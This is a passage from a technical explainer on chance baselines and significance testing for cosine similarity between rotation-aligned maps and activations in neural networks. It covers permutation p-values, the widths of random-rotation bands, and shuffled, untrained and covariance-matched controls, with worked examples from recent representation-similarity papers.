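$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

Adding 1 to each count treats the real alignment as one more draw. If the two models had nothing in common, the estimated rotation would be uniformly random, and the real cosine would be equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ values. The probability that it ranks in the top $b+1$ would then be exactly $(b+1)/(N+1)$.

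*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using $b/N$ instead usually produces too many false positives. Although $b/N$ is an unbiased estimate of how often chance matches the real value, using it as the p-value ignores the uncertainty of that estimate. The problem gets worse as the number of tests grows. In the paper's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each, and no gene has a real effect. About 30 genes will have $b = 0$ and an estimated p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant under any correction for multiple testing.

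*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula with the added ones is exact, including that the draws all differ from one another and from the original arrangement. Shuffled labels can violate this condition because the same shuffle may come up twice, but two random rotations practically never coincide because rotations vary continuously.

The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 draws and 0.001 with 999. Phipson and Smyth point out that using few draws doesn't invalidate the test, but only makes real effects harder to detect. Estimating the edges of the band precisely takes more draws. For a bell-shaped distribution, 999 draws leave each edge uncertain by about 0.08 standard deviations, and 9,999 draws reduce that to about 0.03.

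Shared structure should make the cosine positive, so the natural p-value is the fraction of random cosines above the real one. A 95% band leaves 2.5% of the random cosines on each side, so a real cosine just above the band has a p-value of about 0.025.

Researchers usually test more than one pair of maps. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below the chosen level. Comparing 32 layers in each of ten model pairs makes 320 tests, so a result at the 0.05 level needs a p-value of at most $0.05/320$, and each test needs at least 6,399 draws to reach it. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another makes 1,024 tests, which need at least 20,479 draws each. Holm's method is a little more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest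 with the threshold for one test fewer, and so on until one fails.

Testing many layers of the same two models takes fewer draws with maxima than with a Bonferroni correction, and 999 are enough for any number of layers. In each draw, the researcher multiplies the estimated rotations at all layers by the same random rotation, divides each layer's cosine by its chance standard deviation, and records the largest result. A layer counts as above chance if its real cosine, divided by the same standard deviation, exceeds 95% of these maxima. Using the same random rotation at every layer also preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, which a Bonferroni correction does not account for.

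### How wide the band is

The standard deviation of the random cosines follows from a single fact about Haar-random rotations. Each column of a $d \times d$ rotation $Q$ has length 1, so its squared entries average $1/d$. Flipping the sign of any row or column leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so the entries average zero and different entries are uncorrelated. For any fixed matrix $M$, therefore,

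$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}(QM)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}(QM)^2] = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{d}.$$

Take two $m \times n$ maps that share their input end, so that only the output end rotates. The numerator of the cosine is $\operatorname{tr}(W_B^\top Q W_A) = \operatorname{tr}(Q W_A W_B^\top)$. The band is centred on zero, and the variance of the cosine is

$$\frac{\|W_B W_A^\top\|_F^2}{m\,\|W_A\|_F^2\,\|W_B\|_F^2}.$$

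If the maps share their output end instead, $W_B^\top W_A$ replaces $W_B W_A^\top$ and $n$ replaces $m$.

Now let both ends rotate, with $P$ at the output and an independent $Q$ at the input. For a given $P$, the same fact makes the variance of the numerator $\|W_B^\top P W_A\|_F^2/n$. Averaged over $P$, the random rotation spreads the outputs of $W_A$ evenly over the $m$ output directions, so this becomes $\|W_A\|_F^2\|W_B\|_F^2/(mn)$. Dividing by the squared norms leaves a standard deviation of exactly

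$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}.$$

When the input and output spaces are both randomly rotated, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity does not depend on the maps' singular values, so it is the same for two rank-one maps as for two full-rank maps.

With one shared end, the singular values matter a great deal. The *effective rank* of a map with singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$ is

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_k s_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^4}.$$

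A map with $k$ equal singular values has effective rank $r = k$, and a map dominated by one direction has $r$ near 1. If the two maps respond to the shared input space in the same way, they have the same *Gram matrix*, $W_A^\top W_A = W_B^\top W_B$. In that case, $\|W_B W_A^\top\|_F^2$ is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{m\,r}$.

For square maps with $m = n = 4096$, a common width for language models, the formulas give:

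| Ends with a random rotation | Standard deviation | 95% band if bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| both, drawn independently | 0.00024 | ±0.0005 |
| one, effective rank 50 | 0.0022 | ±0.0043 |
| one, rank 1 | 0.0156 | ±0.031 |

The bands in the bottom rows are much wider because the maps already match at the shared end. Two rank-one maps that read the same direction of model C differ only in their output vectors, so a random rotation has to match just one vector to raise the cosine. Randomising both ends here would make the band 64 times too narrow, and an ordinary chance value of 0.0156 would look like overwhelming evidence.

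Most real pairs lie between these cases, since their Gram matrices agree only in part. If $g$ is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective ranks, the one-ended variance becomes

$$\frac{g}{m\sqrt{r_A r_B}}.$$

When the maps have nothing in common at the shared end, $g$ is about $\sqrt{r_A r_B}/n$ and the variance returns to $1/(mn)$. Ridge shrinkage in both maps raises $g$, which correctly widens the band.

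The formulas can also be used to check code. With 1,000 draws, the standard deviation of the random cosines should match the formula to within a few per cent. A larger gap points to a mistake, such as a missing sign correction or a rotation applied on the wrong side.

In low dimensions the band covers almost every possible cosine. The two $2 \times 2$ maps in the first section have a cosine of 0.91. If their outputs had needed a rotation and the estimated rotation had been the identity, 3.1% of all two-dimensional rotations and reflections would have given a cosine at least as high. The upper edge of the 95% band is 0.92, so 0.91 would fall inside it.

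For data-weighted cosines, if the maps share their input end, replacing each $W$ with $W\Sigma^{1/2}$ turns the weighted cosine into an ordinary one, and the one-ended formula holds. The weighting can drastically lower the effective rank. In the middle layers where Gabriel and colleagues found that two principal components hold at least 98% of the variance, a map that treats all directions alike has an effective rank of about 2 at most after weighting, so its band is nearly as wide as that of a rank-one map. If the input end rotates, each draw changes both the numerator and the weighted norm of the rotated map, so the researcher has to recompute the whole fraction for each draw, and no simple formula applies.

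### Low-rank maps and the 1.96 rule

For a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Random cosines follow this rule well when each is the sum of many small independent contributions. With a random rotation at both ends and two maps of rank one, the cosine is a single product $p\,q$, where $p$ measures how well the maps' output directions match after rotation and $q$ measures the same for their input directions.

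The product of these two nearly normal factors is not close to normal. It is usually tiny, because either factor can be near zero, but occasionally large, when both factors are large. Its central 95% extends to 2.18 standard deviations, so a cut-off of 1.96 would give a false positive rate of 6.5% instead of 5%.

The error becomes serious farther out in the tails. The product exceeds three standard deviations in either direction about 2% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. It exceeds five about 0.2% of the time, compared with less than once in a million. Corrections for multiple testing rely on these outer tails. A researcher who computes p-values from the normal distribution and then corrects for 320 tests could report as significant a rank-one match that chance produces once in 500 attempts.

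The problem shrinks quickly as the effective ranks rise. The excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution, is approximately $6/(r_A r_B)$ when the effective ranks $r_A$ and $r_B$ are small compared with the dimension. It is 6 for two rank-one maps and 0.06 when both maps have effective rank 10.

When only one end rotates, the tails stay close to normal even at rank one, because the cosine is a single entry of a random rotation rather than a product of two. The band is wide in that case, but 1.96 standard deviations is nearly the right cut-off. Taking percentiles of the draws works in all these cases, so there is no need to tell them apart.

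### When one rotation acts at both ends

Some maps begin and end in the same representation space, so the same rotation $Q$ converts both their inputs and their outputs. The random version of $W_A$ is then $Q W_A Q^\top$, and its average over all rotations is not zero. Rotating a matrix in this way preserves its trace, and the only matrices that no rotation changes are multiples of the identity. The average must therefore be

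$$\mathbb{E}[Q W_A Q^\top] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(W_A)}{d}\, I.$$

Taking the cosine with $W_B$ gives the centre of the band:

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(W_A)\,\operatorname{tr}(W_B)}{d\,\|W_A\|_F\,\|W_B\|_F}.$$

This can be a long way from zero when the maps have a large identity part, as maps between the layers of a language model often do. Suppose each map is $I + 0.5\,G$, where $G$ is a matrix of independent noise whose entries have variance $1/d$, and the noise in the two maps is unrelated. Each trace is about $d$. The squared norm of the identity is $d$, and the noise adds $0.25\,d$, for a total of $1.25\,d$. The centre of the band is

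$$\frac{d^2}{d \times 1.25\,d} = 0.8.$$

The two maps share nothing but the identity, and yet *any* rotation gives them a cosine of about 0.8.

Drawing separate random rotations for the two ends turns this into a false positive. At $d = 4096$, the resulting band runs from about −0.0005 to 0.0005, so the observed 0.8 is more than 3,000 standard deviations above its centre. This gap shows that both maps copy their inputs, which was already known from the architecture. With the same random rotation at both ends, the band runs from 0.7999 to 0.8001 and contains the observed value.

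Removing the identity component makes the cosine easier to read. Define

$$W^\circ = W - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(W)}{d}\, I$$

for each map and compute the cosine between $W_A^\circ$ and $W_B^\circ$. Its band has its centre at exactly zero. In the example, the identity accounts for 80% of each map's squared norm, so the raw cosine equals 0.8 plus 0.2 times the cosine of the remainders. A raw cosine of 0.81 then means that the remainders have a cosine of 0.05. That is about 200 standard deviations above chance, although 0.81 looks barely different from 0.80.

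Subtracting the identity changes the reported cosine but not the p-value, provided that every draw applies the same rotation at both ends, because the subtraction then changes every cosine by the same linear formula. It also discards any uniform scaling the models might share, so $\operatorname{tr}(W)/d$ is worth reporting separately for each map.

The band for the remainders has a standard deviation of about $1/d$ when the remainders resemble independent noise and about $\sqrt2/d$ when both are symmetric. Rotating a symmetric matrix leaves it symmetric, so the random versions have only half as many independent entries. The band can also be lopsided, as when each map projects onto a single direction. Their cosine is then the squared cosine between the two directions, which can't be negative. At $d = 4096$, the central 95% of chance values in this case runs from almost 0 to 0.0012. The mean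 plus 1.96 standard deviations would put the upper edge at 0.0009, and 5% of chance values would exceed it instead of 2.5%.

A map from one layer to another joins two representation spaces, and a researcher may have estimated a separate rotation for each. But both spaces belong to the same residual stream, so the two estimates may be nearly equal, and replacing them with independent draws would then bring the false positive back. It is safer to draw one random $Q$ and use $Q R_{\text{out}}$ and $Q R_{\text{in}}$, which keeps the relation between the two estimates and randomises only what they have in common. The normalised trace of $R_{\text{out}} R_{\text{in}}^\top$ measures how similar the estimates are. Independent draws are appropriate when the two spaces have no common axes, as in a map from the residual stream to an attention head's keys.

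Subtracting a multiple of the identity removes only copying that is equally strong in every direction. Ridge maps copy strong directions and suppress weak ones, so what remains after the subtraction still agrees wherever the two models' strong directions correspond. This agreement looks like structure when compared with random rotations, and separating it from anything more specific requires a different kind of baseline.

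### Chance levels published for model weights

Two recent papers compute chance levels for weight matrices, and the formula for a common rotation explains both. They compare Gram matrices or projections, which are symmetric and have positive traces. For the Gram matrix of a map with effective rank $r$, the trace divided by the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt r$. The expected cosine between two randomly rotated Gram matrices is therefore

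$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{d}.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues used the cosine between Gram matrices to measure how far attention heads read from the same directions. For a chance level, they took two matrices of independent normal numbers with $h$ rows, one for each dimension inside the head, and $d$ columns, one for each dimension of the residual stream. They derived an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{h}{h+d+1}.$$

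Their model has $h = 128$ and $d = 768$, which gives $128/897 \approx 0.1427$. A simulation of 1,000 random pairs gave the same value. The general formula also gives this value, because a normal random matrix of this shape has an effective rank of about 109.6, and $109.6/768 \approx 0.1427$.

The chance level of 0.1427 is specific to the simulated matrix, which stands for a head's value weights. These weights read from the residual stream, but the comparison uses their product with the output weights, which write back to the stream. A product of two random matrices has less even singular values, and the same calculation gives a chance level of about $h/(d+2h) = 0.125$. Trained heads may be more uneven still. Two heads with an effective rank of 30 would have an expected cosine of only 0.039 under random rotations, so a measured 0.10 would be well above chance even though it is below 0.1427.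 Rotating the trained matrices themselves avoids guessing their singular values.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the products directly, without forming Gram matrices. The chance distribution for this comparison is centred on zero with a standard deviation of $1/768 \approx 0.0013$, because the two ends of a random product point in independent directions. The value of 0.1427 does not apply to this comparison.

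They found no formula for the data-weighted version, so they simulated that baseline. A simplified case shows how much the weighting can matter. If the activations varied equally along 100 of the 768 directions and not at all along the rest, the formula would apply with 100 in place of 768, and the chance level would be $128/229 \approx 0.56$. A weighted cosine of 0.5 would then be below chance, although it is more than three times the unweighted chance level.

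In *Flag Varieties*, Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026) compared heads by the subspaces their query weights span. The overlap score for two $d_k$-dimensional subspaces is the projection kernel divided by $d_k$, which equals the cosine between the projections onto them. A projection's non-zero singular values are all equal, so its effective rank is $d_k$ and the chance level is $d_k/d$. They confirmed this value to four decimal places with random subspaces, using 100 trials for GPT-2 small and 50 for Llama-3.2-1B.

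| Model | Chance level | Average overlap | Layers above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.083 | 0.188 | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.063 | 0.147 | 24 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 16 of 16 |

The untrained control shows that the architecture and the code don't create the excess by themselves. The last column's criterion of two standard deviations is very easy to meet here, because each layer's score averages over all pairs of heads, and for GPT-2 small the chance standard deviation of that average is only 0.0002. The lowest trained layer, at 0.149, is more than 300 standard deviations above chance.

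Xiao and colleagues note that a model trained on a simpler task might show a similar excess, because their baseline accounts for the dimension of the subspaces but not for the effects of training in general. The average also doesn't distinguish a layer in which all heads overlap somewhat from one in which a few heads are nearly identical. One plausible source of the excess is that all heads in a layer read the same activations, which vary mostly along a few directions, while random subspaces are drawn without regard to those directions.

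The same paper reports how far above chance the subspace of an image network's final features aligns with the subspace that the classifier reads. Across activation functions, the excess was 302 to 336 standard deviations for ResNet-18 and 1,195 to 1,341 for ResNet-50. This doesn't mean that ResNet-50 is four times as well aligned. For the overlap score above, two identical subspaces of any size in $d$ dimensions lie about $d/\sqrt2$ standard deviations above chance. That maximum is 362 for a standard ResNet-18, which has 512 final features, and 1,448 for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048. If Xiao and colleagues used the same score here, both networks are close to their maximum, and nearly all of the difference comes from the narrower chance band in the wider network.

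## Choosing further baselines and what each rules out

A cosine above the chance band is evidence that the rotation estimated from the activations aligns the two maps better than a random rotation would. Random rotations don't change the maps' singular values, so the singular values can't explain the high cosine, and the maps' orientations must be related in some way.

That leaves several uninteresting explanations for the agreement. Activations in both models may vary mostly along a few corresponding directions, so any two fitted maps give those directions the most weight. The models may have started training from the same random weights. Their shared architecture may make the maps similar even before training. All the agreement may come from a single direction, such as the direction of the average activation. Or any two maps between these spaces may agree just as well, regardless of what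 they do. To test one of these explanations, a researcher needs a baseline that keeps the suspected cause and removes the structure of interest.

### Shuffled pairs

The estimated rotation depends on which vector in model A is paired with which vector in model B. For a *shuffled-pair baseline*, the researcher repeatedly re-pairs the vectors at random, refits the rotation, and recomputes the cosine between the unchanged maps. If the real cosine is no higher than the shuffled ones, the overall distributions of the two models' activations are enough to explain it, without any correspondence between individual inputs.

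Rotations fitted to shuffled pairs are not uniformly random. If each model's activations vary along only $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, the shuffled fit always rotates A's $k$ directions onto B's, but with a random orientation within them. For maps confined to these directions, the chance-band width formulas apply with $k$ in place of $d$. At $d = 4096$ and $k = 100$, the band is 6.4 times wider if one end needs a rotation and 41 times wider if both do.

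The difference matters most when the same rotation acts on a map's input and output. Suppose each map copies its model's $k$ strong directions and drops the rest, as a ridge map between neighbouring layers might. The real cosine is 1, but random rotations average only $k/d \approx 0.024$. Shuffled pairs also give 1 in every draw, correctly showing that the maps share nothing beyond copying the strong directions.

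In *DuoJEPA*, Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) used shuffled pairs as a control for rotations between activations. They jointly trained two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector, on chest X-rays and the matching radiology reports. They trained a second pair of encoders on optical and radar satellite images of the same places. Each encoder had an extra layer, the translator, trained to convert its vector into the other encoder's space. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct partner was among the ten nearest candidates, for each direction of conversion.

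| Conversion | X-rays and reports | Optical and radar |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 / 4.0 | 0.45 / 0.25 |
| rotation fitted on shuffled pairs | 3.0 / 4.0 | 0.30 / 0.28 |
| rotation fitted on real pairs | 77.2 / 79.7 | 82.8 / 83.8 |
| ridge map | 74.8 / 77.7 | 83.0 / 85.5 |
| trained translator | 78.7 / 78.7 | 77.3 / 79.2 |
| chance | 5.0 | 0.25 |

The shuffled fit stayed near chance, so the rotation's success depends on the real pairing. The translators had learned something close to a rotation. A rotation fitted to their outputs explained 89–97% of the variance, and a ridge map explained 97–99%. The average cosine between a translator's output and the fitted rotation's output was 0.85–0.89 for the same input and 0.03–0.16 for different inputs. On satellite images, the fitted rotation found the partner more often than the translator did, so training had not reached the best available rotation.

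Shuffling could not show where this relation came from, so Gokmen and colleagues trained the two satellite encoders separately. A rotation then found the partner in only 7.1% and 11.4% of cases, compared with 70.4% and 69.5% for jointly trained encoders after the same number of steps. Joint training seems to have produced most of the rotational relation, although the control was a single run that also changed the weight of one loss term. A ridge map between the separately trained encoders reached 31.7% and 27.8%, so they shared structure that a rotation did not capture.

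Shuffling assumes that every reassignment would be equally likely if there were no relation. Neighbouring words in a document and multiple X-rays of one patient break this assumption. For such grouped data, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call for restricted permutations that preserve the dependence, such as swapping whole documents.

A researcher can also shuffle the pairs used to fit the maps. For maps from A and B into C, this means reassigning C's vectors and refitting both maps, with an independent shuffle for each. If B's activations are an exact rotated copy of A's and both maps use the same shuffle, they fit the same noise, and their cosine after alignment is exactly 1. A researcher can therefore use a shared shuffle as a separate baseline to measure how much the cosine rises because both maps were fitted on the same texts.

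### Untrained networks

The activations of two networks with random weights also correspond input by input, because both networks receive the same inputs. Beating the shuffled baseline therefore doesn't show that the models learned anything. *Reason to Play* (2026), which predicts brain activity from language models, raises this objection to shuffled tests. It cites work on video games in which untrained networks predicted almost as well as trained ones. In its own data, trained models did 6.4 to 6.9 times better than untrained ones.

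For an *untrained baseline*, the researcher gives every model new random weights, runs the same texts through it, refits the maps and rotations, and recomputes the cosine. This tests whether architecture and inputs are enough to produce the agreement.

The baseline fails when untrained networks score higher than trained ones for reasons unrelated to the question. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. CKA fell from 0.81–0.82 with random weights to 0.013–0.015 after training, and Procrustes similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.11–0.12. Only *mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap*, the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common, rose with training, from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30.

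Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large activation dimensions that dominate CKA and Procrustes similarity in trained models. The small sample probably also contributed, since the comparison used at most 48 concepts in spaces of 768 and 896 dimensions. With so few concepts, the usual CKA estimate averages about 0.94 for independent noise, and a rotation can match almost any two sets of vectors. The untrained networks may therefore score high without being similar. Shuffling the pairs within the untrained networks would test this.

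A high score for untrained models does not necessarily explain the score for trained ones. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much local neighbourhoods overlapped between image networks. Two untrained copies of one architecture with different random weights overlapped by 0.72–0.89, but a trained and an untrained copy overlapped by only 0.09–0.28. Training had replaced most of the initial structure, so similarity between trained copies could hardly be left over from it. Comparing a trained map with an untrained one is therefore a useful third measurement, alongside the trained and untrained scores.

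In other cases, much of the score is present without training. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured the cosine of the smallest angle between two subspaces in models that received noise as input. The cosine was 0.745–0.987 in four trained models and 0.615–0.736 after their weights were redrawn at random. The paper attributes the inflated cosine to the trained weights, but training accounts only for the difference between the trained and random values, and in one model the cosine fell only from 0.745 to 0.669.

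Agreement between untrained networks can also be meaningful. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looked for dimensions that recur across 79 untrained image architectures. The more widely a dimension recurred, the better it predicted which of several objects people picked as the odd one out ($r = 0.67$). Even before training, architecture and image statistics may favour distinctions that people make.

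For maps between layers, the researcher should also subtract the identity part from both trained and untrained maps. This part is especially large in untrained transformers because their layers often add little to the residual stream.

### Maps for an unrelated task

Two trained models might give a high cosine for any pair of maps, one from each model. The *unrelated-task baseline* tests this by keeping the models, layers and rotations the same but comparing maps for different tasks. Suppose models A and B each have one map from a country's vector to its capital's and another from a singular noun's vector to its plural's. The baseline is the cosine between A's capital map and B's plural map. If it is as high as the cosine between the two capital maps, the agreement between those maps is not specific to capitals.

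With several tasks, this becomes a permutation test. The researcher computes the cosine between each of A's maps and each of B's, averages the cosines for matching tasks, and compares that average with the averages for all other one-to-one pairings of the tasks. Five tasks have 120 possible pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/120 \approx 0.008$. Four tasks have only 24, so the smallest is $1/24 \approx 0.042$.

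The test assumes that tasks are interchangeable, which is false if some maps are much noisier than others or have a much lower effective rank. Every map therefore needs the same number of examples and a similar fit. Different tasks may also have similar maps. The capital and plural maps, for example, may both copy most of their input, which raises the baseline. Subtracting each model's average map over all tasks removes this common part.

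This kind of baseline doesn't measure what the training objective contributes to every map. Xiao and colleagues raised this doubt about their own results, and settling it would require training a model on a simpler task.

### Random maps with the real covariance

Shuffled pairs change the rotation and keep the maps. A *covariance-matched baseline* keeps the rotation and replaces the maps. For each map, the researcher draws a matrix $G$ of independent normal numbers and forms

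$$W_{\text{rand}} = \Sigma_{\text{out}}^{1/2}\, G\, \Sigma_{\text{in}}^{1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the covariances of the model's real activations at the two ends. The resulting map is random but favours the directions along which activations vary most. The hypothesis is that the real maps agree only because they both favour such directions.

A simple formula gives the width of this baseline using the *effective dimension* $\gamma$ of the activations, which is calculated like the effective rank, but with the variances along the principal directions in place of the squared singular values.

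If the rotations match the two models' principal directions and variances, the cosine between two such random maps averages zero, with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\gamma_{\text{in}}\,\gamma_{\text{out}}}}.$$

At a width of 4,096 and an effective dimension of 100 at both ends, the standard deviation is 0.01 under this baseline and 0.00024 under independent random rotations. A cosine of 0.015 would then be 1.5 standard deviations above chance under this baseline and 61 under independent random rotations. In the middle layers that Gabriel and colleagues examined, the effective dimension is about 2 at most, so the standard deviation is nearly 0.5 and even close agreement would be weak evidence.

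This baseline can be too strict, because training shapes the covariance, and a researcher may want to report that most of the variance in both models lies along the same distinctions. It can also be too lenient, because a real map often partly copies its input, while a matrix of independent numbers has no tendency to do so. One can imitate a real map more closely by multiplying the real activations by $G$, adding noise until the outputs are as hard to predict as the real ones, and refitting with the original ridge penalty.

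In the extreme case, a single direction can account for nearly all of a similarity score. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) compares image networks with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, by which images produce similar responses in each. A measure based only on how responses align with the average response pattern predicted these scores with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 70 conditions of one network, trained and untrained, and 0.79 across 64 conditions of other image models. Centring subtracts the average activation, but inputs can still vary along its direction. To check a pair of maps for this effect, one can remove the average direction from each map's input and output spaces, then recompute the cosine and the chance band.

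### A shared starting point

Two results can agree because they started from the same initialization. Least squares and ridge regression don't use one, but the models do, as does any map trained iteratively.

In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) measured how much agreement came from the initialisation. For each of seven language models, they learned 256 directions, called atoms, that describe how activations shift when a sentence changes meaning. They trained each set five times with different random seeds, always starting from the leading principal components of those shifts. They then matched the atoms one to one to maximise the average absolute cosine. The ranges below cover the seven models.

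| Learned atoms compared with | Average cosine of matched atoms | Similarity of the spanned subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| atoms from another run | 0.659–0.770 | 0.809–0.890 |
| the common starting directions | 0.287–0.340 | 0.621–0.735 |
| random directions | 0.045–0.065 | 0.213–0.305 |

The random comparison uses the same matching procedure, so it includes the increase in similarity that comes from choosing good matches. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 256 random directions has an absolute cosine of about 0.047 with a given atom, which is close to the reported values for models of that width.

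Comparing the atoms with their starting directions shows that the runs don't agree merely because the atoms stayed close to where they began. If an atom kept a cosine of $c$ with its starting direction and otherwise moved at random, its cosine between two runs would be about $c^2$. The average of $c^2$ can't exceed the average of $c$, which is at most 0.34, while the runs agree at 0.66 or more.

The starting point of training can determine the result even if the result no longer resembles it. Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge they have not shown that independent starting points lead to the same atoms. Comparing runs from different random starts would test this directly. For maps between or inside models, the corresponding test uses models trained from different initial weights.

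### What calibration changed for activations

Researchers have argued most about baselines in connection with the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the proposal that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues tested it on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. They shuffled the captions 200 times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold $\tau$. A raw score $s$ with a maximum of 1 then became

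$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

Shuffling revealed two sources of inflation in similarity scores. The chance level of CKA rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in these models. Over that range, the average CKA for independent noise spread evenly across all dimensions would rise from 0.16 to 0.89. Depth also inflates scores because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues therefore applied each shuffle to all layers at once and recorded the highest score.

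Calibration weakened the evidence for global convergence. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

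In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of a maximum over layers grows with the effective dimension, so it can rise with model size even if the real similarity also rises. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's features alone. When they fixed the layer at mid-depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

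Neighbour overlap also depends on sample size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that overlap between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold at $k=1$ as the number of inputs grew, while overlap between models of one modality at most halved. With more inputs, the nearest neighbour is closer, so the comparison becomes finer. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this finer comparison, and *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) cites evidence that overlap is stable when $k$ stays at 1% of the sample. The much smaller fall within one modality suggests that vision and language models agree mainly on coarse groupings.

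*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that global agreement between models also remains after calibration. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all inputs, and finds significant similarity in all 204 model pairs. Agreement on distances was weaker. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees connect an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the local result.

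Better estimators can remove some of the bias without shuffling. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used a debiased version of CKA on 25,000 inputs with 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions, and shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that CKA corrected only for the number of inputs underestimates similarity when a study records few of a network's neurons. With 100 recorded neurons and an effective dimension of 100 in both networks, the estimate would be about half the true value.

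### From activations to maps

If the rotation comes from separate activations, extra dimensions narrow the rotation-aligned cosine's chance band without raising its centre, and too few inputs usually lower the cosine rather than inflating it.

Depth inflates both kinds of comparison, so anyone who reports the best-matching pair of layers needs the previous section's test based on maxima. That test divides each cosine by its own chance standard deviation, so a layer with a wide band no longer sets the threshold for all the others. This reduces the problem that Shi and colleagues identified. Choosing one pair of layers in advance avoids searching for the best match.

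To break the correspondence between inputs, a researcher has to shuffle the rows of an activation matrix, which has one row per input, and then refit the map. Shuffling the rows or columns of the fitted map wouldn't do this, because they are axes, and reordering axes is just one kind of rotation.

The result on distances also matters for maps, because a rotation preserves every distance. If inputs have the same neighbours in two models but lie at different distances from them, no rotation can match the models exactly. Two maps may then have a low rotation-aligned cosine even though the models organise their inputs in similar ways.

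The table matches claims about two maps to the baselines they need, in addition to the random-rotation band.

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The maps' orientations are related | The random-rotation band is enough |
| The agreement depends on matching individual inputs | Rotations refitted on shuffled pairs |
| The agreement is not shared fitting noise | Maps refitted on a common shuffle, or on separate texts |
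| The models learned the shared structure | Maps and rotations refitted in untrained networks, plus trained–untrained pairs |
| The agreement is specific to one task | Maps for unrelated tasks between the same spaces |
| The maps share more than a preference for strong directions | Random maps with the real covariance, and shuffled-pair rotations |
| The agreement involves more than the average activation | The same maps with that direction deleted |
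| Independent training leads to the same map | Models trained separately from different initial weights |
| Some pair of layers matches | The best match over all layers in every null draw |
| Larger models agree more | A separate null for each model size, at layers chosen in advance |

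## Reading the size of a cosine in high dimensions

In thousands of dimensions, a tiny relation between two maps is often easy to detect. Suppose two 4096 × 4096 maps, one inside each of two models, have a rotation-aligned cosine of 0.02. Random rotations at both ends give cosines with a standard deviation of 1/4096, or about 0.00024, so 0.02 is about 82 standard deviations above chance. Yet the best rescaled copy of one map accounts for only 0.04% of the other's squared norm (0.02² = 0.0004).

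### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains the geometry by treating one of two random vectors as the north pole. The cosine between the pole and a random unit vector is one of that vector's coordinates. The squares of the vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt d$. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

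A 4096 × 4096 map has almost 17 million entries, so by the same argument, unrelated maps have a typical cosine of 1/4096. The table shows how a cosine of 0.02 compares with chance for maps of different sizes.

| Size of the maps | Standard deviation of chance cosines | Distance of 0.02 from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.016 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 768 × 768 | 0.0013 | 15 standard deviations |
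| 4096 × 4096 | 0.00024 | 82 standard deviations |

The maps are equally similar in every row, and only the size of the chance band changes. Comparing two models of different widths by their number of standard deviations would therefore mostly compare the widths.

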